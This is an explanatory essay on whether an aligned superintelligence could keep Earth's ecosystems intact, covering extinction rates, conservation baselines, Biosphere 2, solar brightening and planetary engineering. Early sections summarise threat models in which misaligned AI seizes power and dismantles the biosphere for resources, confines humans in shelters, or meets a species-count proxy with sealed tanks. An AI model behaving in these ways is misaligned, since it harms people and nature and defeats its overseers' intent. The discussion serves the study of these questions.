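# Can a superintelligence preserve the existing biosphere?

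## What is the question, and why is it asked of superintelligence?

The biosphere is all life on Earth together with the air, water and soil it depends on. The geologist Eduard Suess coined the word in 1875 for the place on the planet's surface where life dwells. Life has existed for at least 3.5 billion years. Very little matter enters or leaves the biosphere, but energy constantly passes through it. Plants, algae and some bacteria capture sunlight at a rate of around 100 terawatts, most other organisms live off what they make, and the energy ends up as heat that the planet radiates into space. To last, a biosphere therefore needs a steady supply of light and a way to lose heat, as well as its species.

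The question is whether an advanced AI, with goals compatible with human ones, could keep Earth's living ecosystems intact for as long as physics allows. Preservation here means keeping ecosystems alive in place. Seeds in a vault or a perfect digital copy of the Amazon would save much information about ecosystems without preserving them. Preservation also requires more than the survival of some life. Microbes live kilometres down in solid rock, and at least one strain can grow at 122 °C, so Earth could lose every forest and reef and still have life.

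### Superintelligence and alignment

A superintelligence is an AI, or a system of AIs, far more capable than humanity at nearly every task, including science and engineering. Definitions vary slightly. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *What is it to solve the alignment problem?*, defines it as an AI vastly better than any human expert at basically every cognitive task where such superiority is possible, which excludes games as simple as noughts and crosses. A system could meet that definition and still be far from the most powerful one possible. *The Problem*, an essay from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants governments to halt work on superintelligence, compares the minimum to a small nation of brilliant scientists who work around the clock at ten thousand times the normal human speed, each doing about two hundred years of thinking in a week.

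No superintelligence exists as of December 2026. The strongest public models often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. AI has also solved famous open problems in mathematics. Live Science reported that in September 2026 OpenAI published a computer-checked solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow, and that about 10,000 AI agents had found the solution in 88 hours. Developers' methods for aligning and monitoring these models remain imperfect.

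An AI is aligned if the goals it acts on fit what people want or would want on reflection. Its answers to questions about values are not enough to show this because, as MIRI points out, a system can answer an ethics test just as its developers hoped without having human values. On Carlsmith's definition, people have solved the alignment problem once they have built superintelligent agents, can safely draw on those agents' main abilities, and have avoided a "loss of control", in which AIs that act against their makers' intentions come to dominate the planet. The definition does not require permanent safety or perfect AI motives. It also requires only that people have access to the benefits, so people who could use AI to cure cancer, but decline to, have still solved the problem. By the same reasoning, people could solve alignment and then tell their AIs to drain every wetland on Earth.

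### Why superintelligence in particular

Most catastrophes that people fear would damage ecosystems and then end. The asteroid that struck 66 million years ago wiped out about three quarters of all species, and over the following millions of years mammals and birds spread into the niches of those that had died out. If a nuclear war or extreme warming ended civilisation, the smoke would settle, carbon dioxide would slowly fall and trees would grow through the cities. Many people find some comfort in the thought of such a recovery, which depends on the cause of the damage going away.

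A superintelligence whose goals gave nature no weight would continue to compete with living things for sunlight, water and minerals after the first damage, and would use them far more effectively. An essay from MIRI compares humans to crabgrass on a construction site, where the builders bear the grass no ill will. It adds that self-replicating machinery could make Earth uninhabitable within a few months through waste and heat alone. The essay infers that figure from the speed of exponential growth and offers no calculation, so it is better treated as a possibility than an estimate. Redwood Research, an AI safety group, thinks human extinction is unlikely even if misaligned AIs seize power, but its *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* also lists boiling oceans and the dismantling of the biosphere for energy and materials among the possible results of unchecked industrial growth.

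The same engineering could also protect the biosphere. Earth will eventually become uninhabitable without intervention, and a civilisation able to build on the scale of planets might shade it from the brightening Sun or deflect a large asteroid. People today can cut down a forest or protect it, but they cannot take the planet apart or keep it cool for a billion years. If a superintelligence could do both, whether ecosystems survive would depend largely on its goals.

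The number of such systems may matter just as much. Suppose several AIs hold power and only some of them want rapid industrial growth. Redwood Research argues that the growth would go ahead unless the AIs managed to coordinate or the reluctant ones actively fought it. A careful AI that wanted to spare Earth might therefore fail. A singleton would not have this difficulty. Philosopher Nick Bostrom's *What is a Singleton?* (2005) defines the term as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level, able to prevent any threat to its own supremacy and to control the major features of its domain. This could be a superintelligent machine, a democratic world republic, a dictatorship, or even a self-enforcing moral code that everyone adopted. A government of the whole Earth would not qualify while there were independent space colonies within reach. Bostrom thinks a singleton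 might be stable forever, which is attractive if it protects nature. If it does not, the prospect is alarming because no outside society would remain to correct it.

### Four questions in one

"Could a superintelligence preserve the biosphere?" sounds like one question. It contains at least four.

Is preservation physically possible? The Sun is slowly getting brighter, and a planet that receives too much light eventually loses its oceans. If no engineering could shade Earth or dim the Sun, even a benevolent superintelligence could not keep rainforests alive indefinitely.

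An AI that was to look after Earth for millions of years would have to keep that goal through countless repairs and redesigns of itself. Human institutions can change their goals much sooner. A government can found a national park in one decade and open it to mining in the next. *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline*, an online essay about a future in which humans survive without being in charge, holds that even a minimal degree of care for humanity could persist indefinitely, provided that the AIs are competent and coordinated enough to prevent drift in their own values and those of their descendants. Almost all of the dispute is about whether AIs would meet that condition.

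One question is whether anyone can specify the goal of preserving the biosphere, which means stating or teaching it precisely enough that pursuing it hard gives the intended result. Suppose an AI is told to keep the number of living species from falling. It could do this with a very large zoo or rows of sealed tanks, even if the rivers and grasslands outside disappeared. The species count is a proxy, a measurable stand-in for what people wanted, and a powerful system can satisfy a proxy in ways that nobody had in mind.

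An AI that served people faithfully might still edit nature heavily, because people might ask it to. In *Won't AI want to keep us happy and healthy*, a page on the website of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares discuss botflies and screwworms, which lay their eggs in living animals and whose larvae eat their way out. They ask whether most people, given the technology, would really keep this exactly as it is. People might have the insects inject an anaesthetic, or lay their eggs in plants. Even fewer might want to keep malarial mosquitoes, which kill half a million children a year. Yudkowsky and Soares are arguing against the hope that AIs would look after humans as humans look after nature, and they admit they don't know what the human wish to conserve would lead to with unlimited technology.

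A yes to one of these questions does not imply a yes to the next. It was physically possible for seventeenth-century sailors to spare the dodo, but nobody with power over the bird held that goal for long enough. A goal can also last and still be wrong, as it would if the AI whose goal is the species count kept maintaining its tanks for a billion years. And even if ecologists learned to specify exactly what an intact savanna is, people might prefer one in which lions no longer eat zebras alive.

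Four yeses may be unlikely together even if each is likely on its own. If each question has, purely for illustration, an 80 percent chance of a yes once the earlier ones have come out well, the chance of four yeses is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 41 percent. Nobody has real figures to replace these, and the steps may depend on one another in ways that this calculation ignores (a badly stated goal might also be an unstable one). Failure on physics, endurance or specification means that people wanted nature preserved and did not get it. But if human values would not choose preservation, people may have got what they wanted, and the loss, if it is one, lies in their values.

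### What a small target is

Much of the pessimism about specification draws on the idea of a small target, meaning a set of outcomes that is possible but makes up a tiny share of those a powerful agent might aim at. For example, if twenty different watch parts are dropped at random into the twenty places where they belong, they can land in 20! arrangements, about 2.4 quintillion, and only one gives a watch that runs. Trying them all at one per second would take some 77 billion years, but a watchmaker can put the parts in the right places in an afternoon.

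So few of the possible arrangements of a watch's parts make a working watch that one will not come about by accident. But a watchmaker doesn't choose arrangements at random, so the count doesn't show what a watchmaker is likely to produce. MIRI applies the count to humanity. It argues that most states of the world a superintelligence might try to produce would be incompatible with human life, and that treating good and bad outcomes as equally likely because nobody knows the details would be like giving a lottery ticket even odds. Something like the same count should hold for ecosystems, because people and forests need broadly similar air, water and temperatures. To conclude that good outcomes are unlikely because they are few, MIRI also needs the premise that the people who build the system cannot aim it well, which one could reject while accepting the count. MIRI defends that premise separately,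 arguing that developers grow present-day AI systems by training and have little ability to shape the resulting goals precisely.

### Who disputes what

The parties to this dispute are often answering different questions. The most pessimistic argument concerns whether safety can last. Remmelt Ellen's *The Control Problem: Unsolved or Unsolvable?*, which draws on the work of Forrest Landry, argues that long-term safety may be impossible because self-sustaining machine systems would evolve towards conditions that suit machines and kill biological life, a theory known as substrate-needs convergence. A commenter on the essay replies that an aligned singleton would foresee this and avoid it. MIRI thinks that people could in principle build AI with the right goals but are nowhere near knowing how. It adds, in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*, that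 an indifferent AI would not leave Earth even the small fraction of sunlight it needs. Others start from how few resources preservation would take. Redwood Research estimates that preserving Earth would take probably less than a billionth of the resources that AIs could eventually reach, and a commenter on Soares's *But why would the AI kill us?* guesses that an AI would gain only a billionth to a trillionth more resources by killing humans. A faint preference for preservation might therefore be enough, although Redwood Research warns that an AI with only a faint wish to keep people alive might put them in shelters and destroy the biosphere anyway. The most hopeful view assumes that people stay in charge. A commenter on *On Eating the Sun* thinks that humanity would then probably leave the Sun intact, since under any vaguely democratic system most people would want to go on living on Earth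 in their own bodies. That is a reason to expect a habitable planet, but people can want to live on Earth without wanting to preserve every ecosystem and species.

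## What would count as keeping an ecosystem intact?

An ecosystem changes even when nobody touches it, which makes "existing", "intact" and "indefinitely" harder to reconcile than they are for a cathedral. Masons can keep today's cathedral standing and undamaged for as long as they go on replacing its worn stones. But a forest left alone for long enough will turn into a different forest, and anyone who wants to keep today's forest will have to interfere with it.

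During the last ice age, a cold grassland called the mammoth steppe stretched from Spain to Canada. As the climate grew warmer and wetter, forest, bog and tundra replaced it. *Potential plant extinctions with the loss of the Pleistocene mammoth steppe* estimates that between 17 and 59 kinds of plant may have died out over the last 28,000 years. Human hunters probably helped drive the mammoths to extinction, but the steppe would probably have shrunk even without hunters.

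### How quickly species come and go

Most species last for a few million years. *Getting the measure of extinction* (1998) gives averages of 5 to 10 million years for invertebrates and 1 to 2 million for mammals, and says only 2 to 4 percent of the species that have lived in the past 600 million years are alive now. The averages are rough. Live Science's *How long do most species last before going extinct?* cites 3.21 million years for mammals since the age of the dinosaurs, and notes that experts disagree about every group.

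Biologists measure extinction rates per million species-years. At a rate of 1, one species in a million dies out each year, so species last about a million years on average. Researchers long used 1 as the background rate, the rate without people. *Estimating the normal background rate of species extinction* (De Vos, Joppa and colleagues, 2015) compared fossils with family trees built from DNA and concluded that 0.1 is closer. It also estimated that 0.05 to 0.2 new species arise each year per million existing species, so without people, new species would roughly replace those lost or slightly outnumber them.

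Even at the lower rate, all of today's species would eventually go extinct. If every species faces the same constant rate *r*, the share still alive after *t* million years is e^(−*rt*). At a rate of 0.1, about 90 percent of today's species would survive for a million years and 37 percent for ten million. After a hundred million years, about 360 of an original eight million species would remain, along with millions of new ones. At a rate of 1, only 37 percent would survive the first million years.

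People have greatly raised the extinction rate, though nobody knows exactly how much. De Vos and colleagues put it at 1,000 times the background rate, or about 100 extinctions per million species-years. *A review of recent and future marine extinctions* collects estimates for life on land that range from 0.1 to 100, with one as high as 260. Much of the spread depends on which species researchers count. Wiens and Saban (2025), in *Recent extinctions of plant and animal genera are rare, localized, and decelerated*, drew on 989 recorded extinctions of species in the last five centuries. These give a rate of about 12 when divided among the 163,000 species whose status experts had assessed, but about 1 when divided among all of the roughly two million known species. The highest estimates add a very large number of species that may have died out before anyone noticed.

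Wiens and Saban doubt that a mass extinction is under way. They found that 102 genera (groups of closely related species) have disappeared since 1500, less than half a percent of those assessed. Of the lost genera, 76 percent lived only on islands, and the losses peaked around 1900. But in a second study, which Stolte (2025) describes in *Extinction rates have slowed across many plant and animal groups, study shows*, they found that past extinctions predict present danger poorly. Rats, pigs and other introduced animals caused many of the island losses, whereas most threatened species today live on the mainland and are losing their habitat. The International Union for Conservation of Nature (IUCN), which keeps the main list of species at risk, now counts 50,633 as threatened, or 28 percent of those it has assessed, according to the Serbian news report *Alarmantni podaci na Crvenoj listi* (2026).

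### Five things a guardian might be told to keep

People who put an aligned superintelligence in charge of preserving an ecosystem could mean at least five different things by "preserving."

Keeping an ecosystem intact might mean keeping a living population of every species in it today. A superintelligence would then have to prevent every extinction, even one caused by a natural disease or by a better competitor that evolved nearby. It would first have to identify the species. *Ecological science and tomorrow's world* puts the number known to science at about 1.6 million and the number that exist at perhaps 5 to 10 million, so most are still unknown.

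Or they might care about what the ecosystem does, such as storing carbon, making soil, cleaning water and pollinating plants. The guardian must then keep these functions running at suitable rates, but it may replace one bee species with another that does the same job, or even with a machine.

Someone who loves wilderness may want natural processes to run freely, including fire, predation, migration and evolution. A guardian given this instruction must keep out bulldozers and introduced rats but otherwise not intervene, even when a species is dying out for natural reasons. Asteroid impacts and the slow brightening of the Sun are also natural processes, so a guardian that took the instruction literally would eventually let the whole biosphere die.

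Fourth, people might care about individual organisms, such as a particular elephant or oak. The guardian would then have to feed them, treat their illnesses and protect them from predators, which would need other food. It would also have to limit births, because a large cod can lay several million eggs in a season and the sea couldn't support all the offspring if they survived.

Finally, the guardian could keep a copy. It must record genomes, seeds, soils and the position of every tree in enough detail to rebuild the forest later, and must not let the record decay. It need not keep any forest alive in the meantime. A store of this kind is not preservation in the sense used here, but it would be valuable insurance. (Whether a rebuilt forest would be worth as much as the original is a question about values.)

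### One reef over a million years

DRI's *Scientists Uncover Conditions Key to Formation of the Great Barrier Reef* dates Australia's Great Barrier Reef to around 650,000 years ago and describes how it may have begun. Waves used to carry sand north along the coast, where it would have smothered coral. Between 700,000 and 800,000 years ago, the sand piled up into an island, K'gari, which shielded the water beyond it. A guardian that kept the coast exactly as it was a million years ago would have prevented the reef from forming.

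About 20,000 years ago, the sea stood 118 metres lower than it does now, according to the University of Sydney's *rise and fall of the great barrier reef over 30 000 years* (2018). At that level, today's reef would be a line of dry limestone hills. *Response of the Great Barrier Reef to sea-level and environmental changes* uses cores of fossil coral to reconstruct what happened. The reef moved seaward as the sea fell and landward as the sea rose, at 0.2 to 1.5 metres a year. Its growth stopped in five "reef-death events", and corals recolonised each time. If ice ages keep returning about every 100,000 years, there will be about ten more of these cycles in the next million years.

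A guardian that wants free natural processes would let the reef die and re-form repeatedly. The reef has some 1,500 species of fish. At background extinction rates, between about 140 and 950 of them would be gone after a million years, and many of the survivors would have evolved into something else. A guardian that wants to keep the species list would have to prevent every one of those losses. It would also have to hold back evolution in the rest, perhaps by breeding them from frozen eggs and sperm, because a fish that has changed for hundreds of thousands of generations may no longer be the species on the list. A guardian therefore can't both keep the list and let evolution run.

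The other instructions also create conflicts. If the guardian cares only about functions, it might bring in tougher corals from the Red Sea and let them crowd out the local ones. If it cares about individuals, it must move old coral colonies downhill as the water falls and protect them from the starfish that eat them, while also feeding the starfish. The guardian with the copy can let the reef dry out for tens of thousands of years and rebuild it when the sea returns.

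A superintelligence with enough control over the climate might prevent ice ages. That would keep the reef from dying repeatedly and make both the list of species and the ecosystem's functions easier to preserve. But it would mean controlling the planet's climate permanently, which is about as far from free natural processes as one can get. Evolution would still continue in a steady climate.

The guardian could compromise by closely managing one stretch of reef and leaving another alone, but it would still have to decide how much reef goes to each. People have seldom faced this choice because protecting species and leaving nature alone barely conflict over a human lifetime. In a century, background extinction would take at most about 0.15 of a species from those 1,500 fish species, so the two policies look the same.

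### Choosing a baseline

Conservationists measure change against a baseline, a picture of how an ecosystem ought to be, and their choice of baseline can determine the result. Price (2026), in *Wildlife Populations Have Plunged Globally, But Some Buck the Trend*, reports that monitored vertebrate populations shrank by 73 percent on average between 1970 and 2022. Whalers had already killed most of the blue whales by 1970, so using that year as the baseline means accepting their depleted numbers as normal. An earlier baseline includes more species. *The past and future human impact on mammalian diversity* reports that at least 351 mammal species have died out in the last 126,000 years, only 80 of them since 1500, so a superintelligence restoring the world of 1500 would leave out the rest, including mammoths.

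Instead of picking a single year, managers can use the historical range of variation. Ecologists use tree rings, pollen and charcoal to reconstruct how much a place has varied over some centuries, and managers try to keep it within those limits. In the dry pine forests of the American West, scars on old trees show that small fires were frequent, so rangers now light small fires on purpose. The method allows for change, but someone still has to choose the period, and a period of 30,000 years would include a time when the site of the Great Barrier Reef was dry land.

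Canada's national parks law uses ecological integrity instead. A park has integrity if its condition, including its native species and rates of change, is characteristic of its region and likely to persist. This comes closer to what most people mean by "intact", since a forest can burn and regrow without losing its integrity. It is less useful when the climate that shaped a region's characteristic condition has gone.

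Some ecologists would also accept novel ecosystems, which people set in motion but which then sustain themselves with a mix of species that never lived together before. Ascension Island in the South Atlantic had almost no trees when British sailors and botanists began planting them in the nineteenth century. It now has a cloud forest of plants from several continents that catches water from the mist. The forest is a success if judged by its functions but an invasion if judged by which species grew there in 1800. Critics worry that accepting novel ecosystems gives people an excuse to stop restoring what they have damaged.

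The result of an assessment can depend heavily on whether it includes projected changes. In October 2026 IUCN published an assessment of 127 shallow-water coral reef systems. EconoTimes' *IUCN Says 96% of Shallow-Water Reef Systems Face Collapse Risk* (2026) reports that 96 percent fell into the highest category of risk when IUCN included projected warming, but only 24 percent did based on the changes of the past 50 years alone. A collapsed reef still has living things on it, but algae, rubble and sponges have replaced the hard corals, and the reef no longer supports its former variety of life, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Coral Reefs on the Brink* (2026). An AI ordered to avoid changing the world would also need a baseline to measure change against, and would face the same choices.

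### Losses already on the way

Even if a superintelligence ended all human damage to nature on its first day, species would still die out for centuries. Ecologists call these delayed losses extinction debt. When people clear most of a forest, many of its species survive for a while in the remaining patches, in numbers too small to last. A tree can live for 300 years after the last animal that spread its seeds has gone.

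A common rule of thumb for estimating the debt is that the number of species in a habitat grows roughly as its area raised to the power 0.25. A forest that loses 90 percent of its area can keep about 0.1^0.25, or 56 percent, of its species in the long run, and the other 44 percent are the debt. Ecologists dispute how well the rule predicts real extinctions, and the exponent varies from place to place.

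About 543 vertebrate species have disappeared since 1900. *Vertebrates on the brink as indicators of biological annihilation* presents a thought experiment in which the 515 species now closest to extinction also disappear by 2050. The total would then be 1,058, compared with the 9 expected at the background rate. This loss can be avoided, but only by intervening. The California condor was down to 22 birds in 1982, and there are now more than 500 because people caught the birds and bred them in captivity for decades. A superintelligence that wants to keep today's species would have to start intervening at once, while one that stands back to let natural processes run freely would let these extinctions happen.

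### Biosphere 2

Biosphere 2, a 1.2-hectare glass and steel building in Arizona, was built to run a closed ecosystem and cost roughly $200 million. It held a small rainforest, a savanna, a desert, a mangrove swamp, an ocean with a coral reef, and a farm, with about 3,000 species of plants and animals by Scientific American's count. Eight people lived inside from 1991 to 1993, including Nelson, who wrote *Some Ecological and Human Lessons of Biosphere 2* (2018). Energy came in from outside, but the plan was for air, water and food to circulate within. The designers expected losses, so they included far more species than they thought would persist, hoping that if one died out another would fill its role.

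The first problem was a loss of oxygen, which fell from 21 percent of the atmosphere to about 14 percent in about 16 months. Microbes in the rich soil were using up oxygen and giving off carbon dioxide. Nelson recounts that the building's bare concrete absorbed much of this carbon dioxide, which plants would otherwise have turned back into oxygen. The crew became ill, and engineers had to pump in oxygen from outside.

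More than a third of the species in Biosphere 2 died out, including all the pollinating insects, according to Macmillan's *A desert experiment gone awry*. EBSCO's *Biosphere 2* reports that 19 of the 25 vertebrate species were lost. Cockroaches and ants flourished. The crew planted morning glories to take up carbon dioxide, but the vines smothered other plants, including crops. Trees grew brittle and fell because there was too little wind to strengthen them. The World Economic Forum (2025) suggests that the bees may have died because glass blocks the ultraviolet light they use to find flowers.

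How badly the experiment failed depends on what one wanted to keep. It did disastrously at preserving a list of species, but better at preserving ecosystem functions. The farm fed the crew, if meagrely, and the coral reef survived, although the crew had to treat the water chemically and remove algae by hand. The desert turned into scrubland, which Nelson regards as a living system organising itself. But the crew still had to pull up invasive plants and cut the savanna grass, because there were no grazing animals to eat it.

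A superintelligence would probably have avoided the mistake with the concrete. The reaction between concrete and carbon dioxide is ordinary chemistry, and a better planner could have tested a hundred small domes before sealing a large one. The experiment is therefore weak evidence that nobody could ever run a closed ecosystem, but better evidence that such systems can go wrong in many ways. The problems with the wind, the glass and the ants were all simple to understand afterwards, but someone who knew the relevant science perfectly well might have missed any of them.

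Earth is also easier to look after in one respect, because it already works and is enormous. In Biosphere 2, living things held about 100 times as much carbon as the air did, whereas on Earth the two amounts are about equal. Nelson's figures show that carbon stayed in the air for one to four days in Biosphere 2, compared with about three years on Earth, so an imbalance that became dangerous within days there would take far longer on a planet. That gives a guardian more time to correct its errors, but errors can also go unnoticed for longer. Unlike Biosphere 2, Earth could not have oxygen pumped in from outside if it ran short.

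## How long can Earth stay habitable, with and without engineering?

Earth gets its energy from outside, as Biosphere 2 did, but Earth's supply is slowly growing. As the Sun turns hydrogen into helium, its core contracts, which speeds up fusion. The Sun is already about 30 percent brighter than when Earth formed. Haqq-Misra and Wolf (2026), in *Maximum Lifetime of the Vegetative Biosphere*, put its brightness *t* billion years from now at 1/(1 − 0.38*t*/4.55) times today's, or 9 percent higher in one billion years and 20 percent higher in two. In about five billion years the Sun will use up the hydrogen in its core, swell into a red giant and perhaps swallow Earth. Land plants and most land animals would die out long before that.

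### How a brighter Sun kills plants

Rain takes up carbon dioxide from the air and slowly dissolves silicate rock, a process called weathering. Rivers carry the products to the sea, where living things build them into shells of calcium carbonate that sink to the seabed. Tectonic plates carry some of this carbonate down into the mantle, where heat turns it back into silicate rock and frees the carbon dioxide. Volcanoes then return the gas to the air.

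The cycle works as a thermostat because warmth speeds up weathering. When Earth warms, weathering removes carbon dioxide faster than volcanoes supply it, which weakens the greenhouse effect and cools the planet. This takes about half a million years, which is too slow to counter present global warming but fast enough to keep pace with the Sun's gradual brightening.

Weathering cools Earth by removing carbon dioxide, which plants need to live. If weathering responds strongly to warmth, Earth will stay cool but its plants will starve, whereas a weak response will leave them enough carbon dioxide but they will eventually overheat.

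Plants differ in how much carbon dioxide they need to survive. The air now holds about 430 parts per million (ppm). Most plants, including rice, wheat and nearly all trees, use C3 photosynthesis, which many studies assume fails below 150 ppm. C4 plants, such as maize, sugar cane and many tropical grasses, concentrate the gas inside their leaves and can live on 10 ppm or less.

### From 100 million years to 1.86 billion

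In *Life span of the biosphere* (1982), Lovelock and Whitfield warned that carbon dioxide was already close to its lower limit. Their model reached 150 ppm in only 100 million years, which they took as the end of the biosphere. In *The life span of the biosphere revisited* (1992), Caldeira and Kasting noted that C4 plants would survive. They calculated that these plants would starve in 0.9 billion years or, if they did not, die from heat in 1.5 billion. Later estimates mostly stayed near a billion years. In *Biotic feedback extends the life span of the biosphere* (2001), for example, Lenton and von Bloh estimated that overheating would end the biosphere in 0.8 to 1.2 billion years.

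Graham, Halevy and Abbot (2024), in *Substantial extension of the lifetime of the terrestrial biosphere*, raised the figure to between 1.6 and 1.86 billion years, mainly by changing the strength of the thermostat. Their equation for the rate of weathering *W*, relative to its present rate *W*₀, is

*W*/*W*₀ = e^((*T* − *T*₀)/*T*ₑ) × (*p*/*p*₀)^β

where *T* is the average surface temperature, *p* is the amount of carbon dioxide in the soil, and *T*₀ and *p*₀ are their reference values. *T*ₑ is the warming that multiplies weathering by about 2.7, and β sets the effect of carbon dioxide. Caldeira and Kasting used 13.7 degrees for *T*ₑ. Recent evidence from past climates favours about 31. With the old value, ten degrees of warming doubles the rate of weathering, but with the new one it adds only 38 percent.

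Plants also affect the thermostat. Roots and soil organisms release carbon dioxide, which keeps its level in soil about ten times as high as in the air and speeds up weathering. As plants die back, weathering slows and removes less carbon dioxide from the air. In the main simulation by Graham and colleagues, atmospheric carbon dioxide stops falling after about 1.1 billion years and rises for a while. Heat, rather than a lack of carbon dioxide, kills the remaining plants.

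The longest estimates rely on the heat tolerance of one grass. Earlier studies assumed that land plants die at 50 °C, but Graham and colleagues chose 65 °C because a panic grass on volcanically heated ground stayed healthy for weeks with its roots at that temperature for ten hours a day. It did so only when its roots hosted a fungus infected with a particular virus. This is fair evidence that some plant could survive on a very hot Earth, but poor evidence that anything like a present-day ecosystem could. In the same simulation, C3 plants die out after 0.8 billion years, or after 0.5 billion with the older value of *T*ₑ, so nearly all forests would disappear at least 800 million years before the last grass.

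Volcanoes and the seabed add more uncertainty. Zhu, Graham and Abbot (2025), in *Seafloor Weathering and Stochastic Outgassing Unlikely to Significantly Shorten the Future Lifespan*, extended the model and found that strong weathering of the ocean floor could cut about 300 million years from the total and make starvation the cause of death again. They also let volcanic output vary at random. The share of simulated biospheres that died within 0.8 billion years rose from under 1 percent with small variations to 84 percent with very large ones. The intermediate setting that best matches the geological record also produces a sizable share of early deaths, so the title is a little more reassuring than the results. Zhu and colleagues say only that the chance of plants dying out within a billion years stays below 50 percent. However, those runs assume strong seafloor weathering, and the model sometimes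 shuts off the volcanoes almost completely, which may be unrealistic.

### The estimate from a three-dimensional model

All these studies used climate models that treat Earth as a single point, or at most as a column of air or a set of latitude bands. Haqq-Misra and Wolf instead used ExoCAM, which calculates temperature, wind, clouds and rainfall across the globe and at different heights. They ran it 29 times with different levels of sunlight and carbon dioxide. When the Sun brightened, Earth generally warmed less than in the simpler models, which suggests that it will overheat later than the earlier studies estimated.

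Simulating two billion years of weather would take far too much computing, so Haqq-Misra and Wolf looked at two extremes, weak and strong weathering. For weak weathering, they held carbon dioxide at 400 ppm and let Earth warm. The average temperature rises from 15 °C today to 36 °C in 1.5 billion years, then jumps to 75 °C by two billion. For strong weathering, they held the temperature at 15 °C and calculated the carbon dioxide level needed to keep it there, which falls to 135 ppm after half a billion years, 34 ppm after one billion and 6 ppm after 1.5 billion. The times at which each path crosses a biological threshold give the following limits.

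| Weathering | What ends plant life | Billions of years from now |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | Carbon dioxide below 10 ppm, the usual limit for C4 plants | 1.35 |
| Strong | Below 2.9 ppm, a newer limit for C4 plants | 1.64 |
| Strong | Below 1 ppm, a tentative limit for cacti and some water plants | 1.84 |
| Weak | Average temperature above 50 °C, too hot for most land plants | 1.68 |
| Weak | Above 65 °C, too hot for all land plants | 1.87 |

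The 1 ppm limit is the least certain. Many cacti and agaves take in carbon dioxide at night and store it as acid, and some reuse the carbon dioxide their own cells release. Some water plants can use dissolved bicarbonate instead, which strong weathering would make more plentiful. But nobody has measured how such plants fare at 1 ppm, and Haqq-Misra and Wolf call for laboratory work. The limit of 1.87 billion years agrees closely with the longest estimate from Graham and colleagues, though partly because both studies use 65 °C.

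Neither extreme is a forecast, because the simulations show settled climates at chosen moments and do not include a working carbon cycle. The real path may lie somewhere between them. The oceans could also disappear before land plants die out. In another three-dimensional model, Earth enters a runaway greenhouse in about 1.1 billion years, with evaporation and warming reinforcing each other until the seas are gone. Wolf's earlier estimate was about 2.2 billion years. Evolution might help plants adapt, and the *White Paper on Phototrophic Biosignatures* (2026) lists this among the factors that better estimates should include. Without engineering, land plants probably have between one and two billion years left, and forests have less.

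### Hazards that arrive sooner

Supervolcanoes erupt roughly as often as the ice ages that would keep drying out the Great Barrier Reef. Toba, in Sumatra, threw out more than a thousand cubic kilometres of rock and ash about 74,000 years ago. An asteroid as large as the one that struck 66 million years ago hits Earth perhaps once in 100 million years, which would mean about ten more in the next billion. Harry (2026), in *Retaining Earth's Habitability Beyond the Life of the Sun*, counts over 37,000 known near-Earth objects of all sizes and notes that people have already deflected an asteroid. Rarer dangers also matter over such long periods. Harry cites a 1 percent chance per billion years that another star will pass within 100 times Earth's distance from the Sun, which could disturb the planets' orbits.

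Life has survived every past ice age, eruption and impact, so a superintelligence wouldn't have to stop such disasters to preserve a biosphere of some kind, but it would have to stop most of them to preserve today's species. If it were told to let natural processes run, it would need a rule for which disasters to allow.

Stopping all volcanoes would be a mistake under almost any instruction a superintelligence might be given. Volcanoes replace the carbon dioxide that weathering removes, and in simulations by Zhu and colleagues, plants starved when that supply dropped. A careful superintelligence might drain heat from a few dangerous magma chambers and leave the other volcanoes alone.

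### Shading Earth

Jebari and Sandberg (2022), in *Ecocentrism and Biosphere Life Extension*, argue that human technology could prolong the life of the biosphere, perhaps by several billion years. Keeping plants from running out of carbon dioxide would be fairly easy on its own. Volcanoes release about 0.3 billion tonnes of the gas a year, and cement works already release roughly five times that much by baking limestone. But extra carbon dioxide would warm a planet that was already getting too much sunlight, so a superintelligence would have to deal with the sunlight as well.

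The simplest way to keep Earth habitable as the Sun brightens is a sunshade. It could sit at L1, a point about 1.5 million kilometres from Earth towards the Sun, where an object can circle the Sun in exactly one year and so stay between the two. *The search for a strategy for mankind to survive* (Taube and Seifritz, 2008) proposes a perforated screen there with a radius of 16,000 kilometres. In five billion years, when the Sun will be 84 percent brighter, the screen would have to block 46 percent of the light. To cancel the brightening of the next billion years, it would need to block only about 8 percent. If the shade kept temperatures steady, weathering would not speed up, so the shade would protect plants from carbon dioxide starvation as well as heat.

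If the screen were a millimetre thick, it would take 370 cubic kilometres of material. In aluminium, it would have a mass of about a trillion tonnes, less than a ten-millionth of the Moon's. Launching it from the Moon would take at least 3 million joules per kilogram, for a total of roughly five years of humanity's present energy use. An electromagnetic launcher could do the work slowly, since there are hundreds of millions of years to spare.

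Keeping the shade working would be harder than building it. An object at L1 drifts away unless something keeps correcting its position, and sunlight pushes on the screen, so it would have to sit slightly closer to the Sun than L1. Taube and Seifritz give spacecraft a life of about 50 years. At that rate, the guardian would replace the shade 20 million times in a billion years. If the shade failed in the first billion years, the sunlight reaching Earth would rise by at most 9 percent, and the oceans would take years to warm. That would leave some time for repairs, though a failure would become more dangerous as the Sun brightened.

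### Moving Earth

The guardian could also move Earth farther from the Sun. In 2001, Donald Korycansky and colleagues proposed steering an icy body, more than 100 kilometres across, past Earth about once every 6,000 years. At each pass, the body's gravity would pull Earth forward a little and widen Earth's orbit. The body would then swing past Jupiter to regain the energy it had lost. After about a million passes, Earth would be 1.5 times as far from the Sun. Taube and Seifritz calculate that moving Earth out to the distance of Mars would take 9 × 10³² joules. Jupiter's motion would supply nearly all of that energy, so the guardian would only have to steer the icy body.

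A steering error could cause an impact that would kill everything larger than bacteria. If each pass had a one-in-a-million chance of an impact, the chance of at least one in a million passes would be 63 percent. Each pass would also raise tides about ten times as strong as the Moon's and could disturb the Moon's orbit.

Harry suggests replacing the icy body with a thin stream of oxygen from Jupiter, which would do little damage if it hit the atmosphere. Moving Earth 20 percent farther from the Sun would take about a third of an Earth mass of oxygen over 100 million years. Harry puts the flow at 120,000 tonnes a second, but delivering that much oxygen in that time would require about ten times as much. The plan would use about 10²⁵ joules a year, over ten thousand times humanity's current energy consumption. Harry simulated 100 million years of the new orbit and found it stable, but Earth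 would have to stay there for billions of years.

### Removing mass from the Sun

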